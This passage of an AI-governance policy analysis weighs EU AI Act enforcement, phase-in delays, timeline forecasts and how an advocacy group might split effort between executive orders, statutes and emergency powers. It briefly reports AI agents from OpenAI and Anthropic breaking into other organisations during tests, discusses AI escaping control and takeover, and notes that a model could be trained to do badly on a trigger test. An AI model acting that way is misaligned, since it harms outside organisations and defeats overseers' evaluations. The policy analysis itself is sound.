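| 4 years | 85%, 68% | 21% | 72%, 60% | 16% |
| 12 years | 66%, 61% | 7% | 62%, 59% | 6% |

For someone with a four-year median AI timeline, the 16-month delay to the hiring rules removes about three times as large a share of coverage as it does for someone with a twelve-year median. A second delay of the same length would bring the total loss to 37% for the four-year median and 14% for the twelve-year median.

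A delay can still be worth accepting if it reduces the risk of repeal enough. With a four-year median, delaying the hiring rules is the better choice only if refusing would have raised their repeal rate from 3% to more than about 8% a year. With a twelve-year median, a rise to just 3.7% would be enough. Industry and several governments were pressing for changes to the Act, so a small increase in the risk of repeal is plausible, but an increase to 8% is much less so.

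Studies of how long laws last mostly miss this kind of loss because they record whether a law is in place, not whether its main duties started on time. Their low repeal rates therefore overstate the value of laws with long phase-in periods, especially for people with short AI timelines.

### Whether the Act can keep up

European experts were unsure from the start whether the Act would suit more capable AI. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements among experts, held with 29 participants from April to June 2024. One question was how likely the Act's "risk-based approach to regulating AI use cases and products" was to prove future-proof as general-purpose AI improved. Of the 21 who answered, 43% chose the neutral answer, 10% thought this very unlikely, 14% unlikely, 24%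 likely and 10% very likely.

The panel was lukewarm even though it had little reason to be hostile, since only two of the 22 people in that round worked in industry. The panel also gave its verdict before the Act entered into force. The question was mainly about the rules on uses, which classify AI by purpose and so fit badly with a model that has thousands of purposes. One participant noted that the final text dealt with general-purpose models separately and could be updated, but added that past updates had been slow. The EU has since amended the Act quickly through the omnibus, but that change was a delay. Nobody has yet tested whether the EU can tighten the model rules as fast.

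In the second round, 67% of respondents said that enough resources for enforcement were very important to keeping the Act up to date, while only 17% said the same of the risk-based approach. Four in five rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, which in the survey question included codes of practice. The current code is stricter than the term "self-regulation" suggests, because the AI Office can now fine companies that break the duties behind it.

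Resources are a weak point. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office. The omnibus calls for "adequate" staff and money but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and take a model off the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By 6 December 2026 it had fined no one under these powers.

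The AI Office has moved steadily, though. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of the most capable models got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their agents' break-ins at other organisations, but the office found these insufficient.

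*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. By then more than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In June the US Commerce Department had restricted two of Anthropic's models with a single letter. If the critical period lasts only six months, an EU investigation that opens at the start of it might not finish before it ends.

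### Models that stay inside the company

The biggest legal doubt about these cases is whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' break-ins happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October thought the exemption left the AI Office without authority over testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument has some support in the text, which requires providers of the most capable models to address risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The argument would be strongest for a model already on sale in Europe.

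The Act is even harder to apply to an AI that a company never sells. Under one of its recitals, which guide how courts interpret it, a model used only for internal processes does not count as being on the market, provided it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A system used only for its developer's own AI research would probably meet those conditions. Removing it from the European market would be no penalty, since nobody there could buy it. California's law goes further because its reporting duties cover internal use.

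Europe has real influence over American developers when it comes to the models they sell. They don't want to lose the European market, and it is usually simpler to test and secure one model for everyone than to keep a separate European version. IAPP reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before the enforcement powers began. Anthropic was slower to open Mythos to European officials, and a Commission spokesperson said the office would ensure access, if needed, once it had those powers. But a company can also release a model later in Europe, or accept a fine to stay ahead. The Delphi panel was close to neutral on whether other countries would widely copy the EU's rules, with an average of 3.16 on a five-point scale.

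The model rules already apply, so at a 3% repeal rate their coverage is 92%, 85% and 66% at medians of two, four and twelve years, higher than for any of the American measures. If there is only an even chance that the rules reach the system that matters, the four-year figure drops to 43%, the same as for the illustrative executive order. For someone with a four-year median, a ruling that the Act covers dangerous internal tests would therefore be worth far more than restoring the hiring rules' original schedule.

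## How to divide effort between fast and slow policy

Few advocacy groups have enough staff to lobby the White House, Congress and Brussels at once. To choose among them, a group has to judge how likely each AI timeline is and how much influence its work would have in each. People who work on AI safety have debated the likelihood of different timelines far more than how much influence their work would have.

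### Whether later work can wait

The simplest argument for concentrating on short timelines is that groups can postpone work aimed at longer ones. If the critical period begins in 2028, only work done now will help, but if it begins in 2038, a group could start in 2029 and lose little.

This is truer of a research paper than of a statute. The illustrative statute needs three and a half years of work before its duties apply, so they would apply in mid-2030 if a group starts now and in mid-2032 if it starts in two years. If the group waits, the statute would not cover cases in which the critical period begins between those dates. This reduces its coverage by about a tenth if the median time until the critical period is twelve years, but by almost a third if it is four. People with the longest timelines therefore lose the least by postponing slow policy.

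A related argument is that a group can switch from planning for short timelines to planning for long ones more easily than the reverse. Staff who prepare for 2028 can start a slower project in 2029 if nothing has happened. But if they spend 2027 on a project meant for 2035 and timelines turn out to be short, they have lost a year of preparation. However, a group can reassign its staff more easily than it can change its reputation. If it told Congress to expect disaster by 2028 and none came, few people might listen to it in 2031.

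Early critical periods are also more neglected, and they are easier to plan for because the companies and officials are familiar. Both points favour work on this administration, although we can know who will be president in 2028 without knowing what he will do.

How to divide effort also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. A person who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may believe that most of the remaining danger lies in unusually fast timelines, and so focus on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may instead see a slow timeline as humanity's best chance and want to put effort into making the most of it. They would have to agree on the size of the risk before either could persuade the other.

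People often argue for planning around longer timelines because the Trump administration seems unlikely to accept new regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Congress had no consensus either. The FRONTIER Act began with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the November election, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an appetite for strict AI rules among the new members but noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. The veto makes statutes harder to win before 2029, but it is a much weaker reason to avoid working on executive action. Someone who expects the critical period in 2028 can't wait for a more willing president.

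### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's January note questions whether short timelines offer more leverage at all. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first. AI then improves very quickly, and governments have barely adapted.
- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China might. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and society has had a decade to get used to AI.
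- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

The note distinguishes preventing an AI takeover from improving the future in other ways, such as stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, while other improvements are worth more if a takeover is unlikely, since a takeover would wipe out the gains.

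The note's two authors each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover by guessing four probabilities for each date and multiplying them. The product is roughly the chance of a future close to the best possible one. The table gives both sets of guesses.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
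| Having enough people with good enough values in power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| Avoiding later failures, such as fixing on the wrong values too early | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

(The note prints 14% for the first author's 2045 result, but the four guesses multiply to 16%.)

The two authors' estimates of how likely such a future is differ about fourfold, but both are higher for medium timelines than for short ones, by 29% and 54% (the note rounds this to 30–50%). The risk of extreme concentration of power lowers the 2027 figure, and China's greater influence lowers the 2045 one. The authors have little confidence in the result and say that short timelines could have come out ahead if they had done the exercise on another day.

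If the estimate is right, someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by 30–50% more there than in 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this test. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so Forethought suggests they focus on 2035. It tentatively suggests 2045 for people who want to improve the future in other ways.

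Policy advocates can start immediately, but a new statute can't apply by the end of 2027. For them, the advice to focus on short timelines means working on orders, emergency procedures and plans that officials could use at once. Forethought's example of slower work is backing candidates for junior office, which helps mainly on longer timelines, once the candidates have risen to more powerful posts.

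By design, the note also leaves out how likely each date is, and those odds have changed since January. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should favour work aimed at 2027, even if success in 2035 would be worth 50% more.

### Hedging across the field

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues against planning around any single date. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, top-expert AI had only a 35% chance of arriving during the most likely presidential term. A plan made for that term alone would not protect against an early arrival or take advantage of a late one. Ord also warns ministers against choosing whichever credible date suits them, which would be like a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

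Ord recommends dividing effort between short and long timelines, but leaning somewhat further towards short ones than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should focus more on short timelines. People who already work on AI risk may focus on them too much, though Ord isn't sure, since it is hard to see everything the field is working on. If someone's best option before considering timelines would take five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it will still be their best option about half the time after they take timelines into account.

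Long timelines are also a reason to compromise less with whoever holds power today, especially on durable policy. A concession made to get this president to sign a statute could still weaken the law in 2038, whereas a concession in an executive order may disappear with the order.

In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht agrees that the field should diversify but thinks each organisation should bet on one prediction. Openings for AI policy are short, and a group can use one only if it already has the right allies and a record of caring about the issue. For example, a group that expects mass job losses should be building ties with unions years ahead. Groups that hedge end up with middling credibility on everything. Leicht accepts that a wrong bet could end an organisation and relies on funders to keep the field as a whole balanced.

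That works only if somebody tracks which predictions groups are betting on. If every group separately picks the most likely prediction, they will all prepare for the same one, and Ord's uncertainty about how the field divides its effort suggests that nobody is checking. A group should therefore find out what similar groups are doing before it specialises.

### Steps people might regret

A group that can't settle on a timeline can look for policies worth having on any of them. In *Import AI 405*, a newsletter issue from March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Clark listed four: independent testing of models, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and power stations, and better security at AI companies. Clark thought these would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

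Stronger steps would help more on short timelines, but people might regret them on long ones. Clark's examples were security strict enough to make employees miserable, mandatory testing before release, and dramatic public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. Mandatory testing would slow companies down and might provoke a backlash, as California's SB 1047 did. If the demonstrated dangers never appeared, policymakers might ignore the next warning.

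Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort policies in much the same way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test models and forums for international talks are useful whenever advanced AI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. Even a government that waits has to prepare, because legislation to expand unemployment insurance and retraining takes years.

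Neither list accounts for how easily a government can undo a policy, which largely determines how much anyone would regret it. If mandatory testing proves pointless, the next president can revoke an order that requires it, but a statute may require companies to keep running the tests for decades. A group that is unsure about timelines should therefore seek quick policies, or statutes with sunset clauses, for measures it might regret, and permanent laws only for those it would want on any timeline.

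Dean Ball's case for waiting is also strongest against permanent law. Ball was the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan and has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90% and thought five to ten years plausible. But he also argued that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape what follows and are hard to escape.

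Ball's example is open-source AI. If one AI company became worth $50 trillion, freely available models might be the main check on its power, and early rules written to prevent misuse could have eliminated them. He also accepts that open models might be terrible. He thinks nobody knows enough yet to take large steps, but he supports small ones. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, notes that Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but backed SB 53 a year later, after seeing what the new reasoning models could do.

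Waiting is a problem because slow policy has to start before the answers are known. Five to ten years from the interview is late 2030 to late 2035. If work began now, a statute with the illustrative lead time would apply in mid-2030, just before that period starts. Every year of delay would leave another year of the period uncovered. Ball's argument is a good reason to keep an early statute narrow and easy to amend, but it only weakly supports delaying the work.

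*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, recommends preparing for big decisions before making them. Most of the group's staff tentatively agreed with the post. It proposes a joint committee of Congress that would spend two years investigating how fast AI might improve, with the power to subpoena company leaders. It also recommends that the government keep a register of AI chips and their owners, and develop equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Together, these would make it possible to verify an agreement with China to slow AI development. The post leaves export controls off its list of priorities because the group's staff disagree about whether they help.

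Another advantage of the committee and the register is that neither needs a new law. The House and Senate together can create a joint committee by a resolution that the president cannot veto. The Commerce Department could start a domestic register with the same information-gathering powers it used for Biden's survey of AI companies. The data-centre equipment would take much longer, because somebody still has to invent it and the government would then need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

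### Slow laws that prepare fast action

Winter and Bullock turn this kind of preparation into a full strategy, which they call "radical optionality". The government would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up its ability to regulate well if that proves necessary. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form the risks will take, that governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with such military importance, and that learning to do so takes years. They conclude that governments should spend almost any amount on preparation that doesn't hold back innovation, even if it has only a 5% chance of helping. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, chose the idea as a theme for its research in 2026.

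The strategy would give the government several things it now lacks:

- **Information.** The largest developers would report to a federal agency on their tests and security, and auditors would later check what they said. Winter and Bullock estimate that Biden's draft reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies themselves had not objected to the basic idea.
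- **Whistleblowers.** SB 53's special protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. A bipartisan Senate bill would protect people at any AI company who told a federal agency about a serious danger, even if the company had broken no law.
- **People.** Agencies would hire faster and pay more, and a reserve of outside experts could join them in an emergency.
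- **Security.** Federal standards would help companies protect their models from foreign spies, and the government could make compliance a condition of grants and contracts.
- **Shared warnings.** Officials would clarify that companies don't break antitrust law by telling each other about dangers.

Much of this could begin as quick policy. A president can order agencies to recruit, write security standards and issue antitrust guidance without Congress, but permanent reporting duties and nationwide whistleblower protection need a statute. A group could win part of the package from this administration while working on a bill for the rest, and agencies would already have some of the staff they needed when the bill passed.

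Winter and Bullock treat money as almost unlimited, which may be right for a government facing a change as large as the industrial revolution. That assumption doesn't help an advocacy group decide which request to make first, because the group has limited access to lawmakers even when a policy is cheap. Winter and Bullock themselves report that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

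The package also leaves out the wider emergency powers that a government would need most in a sudden crisis. Winter and Bullock accept that the executive branch would have to act quickly and decisively if AI escaped control or helped terrorists design a biological weapon. But they decided not to propose these powers because a government could use them against its opponents. They cite the Department of War's contract dispute with Anthropic, in which the department appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company for a lawful negotiating position. Yet in a real emergency, officials might need such powers to cut off a company or force it to change a model.

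This caution has drawbacks. Without a power designed to stop dangerous models, an agency that discovered one would have to stretch an existing power, as Commerce did with export law in its June letter to Anthropic. Existing powers are also open to abuse, and they come with fewer safeguards than Congress could write into a new one.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) goes further than radical optionality. It says progress could become too fast for normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in. It asks policymakers to consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given time, ways to pause particular AI research jobs at data centres, and emergency plans for a loss of control. Its co-authors include Clark, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and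 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The paper shares the worry about abuse and warns that a badly designed power could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

A president might also leave such a power unused. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues were wary of treating AI milestones as trip wires, because AI had already passed many remarkable ones and no single one had caused a dramatic change in policy. The release of Mythos has since helped produce only a voluntary order, and the administration has loosened chip controls it could have kept.

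Congress could try to remove the discretion by writing a rule that takes effect automatically when AI reaches a stated ability. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, doubts this would work. A vague trigger would leave companies unsure when the rule applies, but if the trigger is a precise test score, a developer could train its model to do badly on the test. Lawmakers also get little credit for a law that does nothing until some future date. Since Leicht wrote in July 2025, the break-ins by AI agents have probably made such a law easier to explain to voters, but they have not made the tests harder to cheat.

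FRONTIER's emergency power relies on an official's judgement instead, so its value depends on the chance that the official will act. Suppose Congress passes a standing power in 18 months and it takes effect immediately, two years before the duties in the illustrative statute. If the power, when used, would do as much good as the duties, it is the better choice only if the probability that officials would use it when needed is above 50% for a median timeline of two years, 71% for four years and 89% for twelve. People with short timelines can therefore favour the power even if they have considerable doubt that the president would use it, while people with long timelines should usually prefer duties that apply whoever is in office.

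Making a power easier to use generally makes it easier to abuse, but some safeguards reduce either abuse or inaction without worsening the other. Short time limits and a prompt hearing make the power harder to use as a punishment. To discourage inaction, Congress could require the commerce secretary to give a signed written answer to an auditor's warning within a few days and send it to both parties' committee leaders, though the secretary could still refuse to act.

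### An allocation for one advocacy group

A group in December 2026 could divide its staff among three projects. The first is an executive order that uses existing powers to make companies report escaped agents and other serious incidents. The second is a statute that requires testing and audits. The third is a law that creates a standing power to stop a dangerous model.

The group assumes that the order would apply from mid-2027, the standing power from mid-2028 and the testing duties from mid-2030. It gives the order a 50% chance of surviving each change of president, and each law a 90% chance. It also assumes that officials would use the standing power in half of the cases that called for it. Assigning the whole staff to the order would raise its chance of adoption by ten percentage points, and assigning them to either law would raise that law's chance by five. A law would do twice as much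 good as the order, so these two differences cancel out.

One timeline distribution follows Kokotajlo's November view, with a 50% chance that the critical period begins in the present term and the rest spread over later terms as in his March forecast. The other follows Ord's forecast, which puts the critical period much later. Interpolating between Ord's published figures gives about 10% for the present term, 18% for each of the next two and 54% after that.

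| Policy | Coverage on the short distribution | Coverage on the long distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 54% | 28% |
| Statute with testing duties | 37% | 72% |
| Standing power | 56% | 73% |
| Standing power, counting only cases in which officials would use it | 28% | 37% |

The tenth lobbyist to visit an office achieves less than the first, so the group should divide its staff among projects. If every extra employee added as much as the last, it should instead put everyone on the order under the short distribution and everyone on the testing duties under the long one. The next table assumes that doubling a project's effect takes four times as many staff, which makes the best share for each project proportional to the square of its value. Each cell gives the percentages of staff for the order, the testing duties and the standing power, in that sequence.

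| Assumption | Short distribution | Long distribution |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 57, 27, 16 | 11, 71, 18 |
| A likely veto halves the effect of all work on Congress | 84, 10, 6 | 32, 54, 14 |
| Officials would use the standing power 90% of the time | 42, 20, 37 | 8, 50, 42 |

How to split staff between the order and the testing duties depends on timelines. A group that gives equal weight to both timeline distributions should put about 29% of its staff on the order, 52% on the testing duties and 18% on the standing power. The expected veto shifts staff towards the order under either distribution, but the testing duties still get more than half if timelines are long.

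Timelines make little difference to the standing power's share, which is 16% on one distribution and 18% on the other. The group's confidence in officials matters much more: if the group expects them to use the power 90% of the time instead of half the time, the share more than doubles on both distributions. Two colleagues who disagree by a decade about AI timelines could therefore agree on how much work to put into an emergency power, provided they agreed about how a president would behave in an emergency. They could also raise the odds that officials use the power by spending some of that time on the clause that requires a commerce secretary to respond to an auditor's warning.
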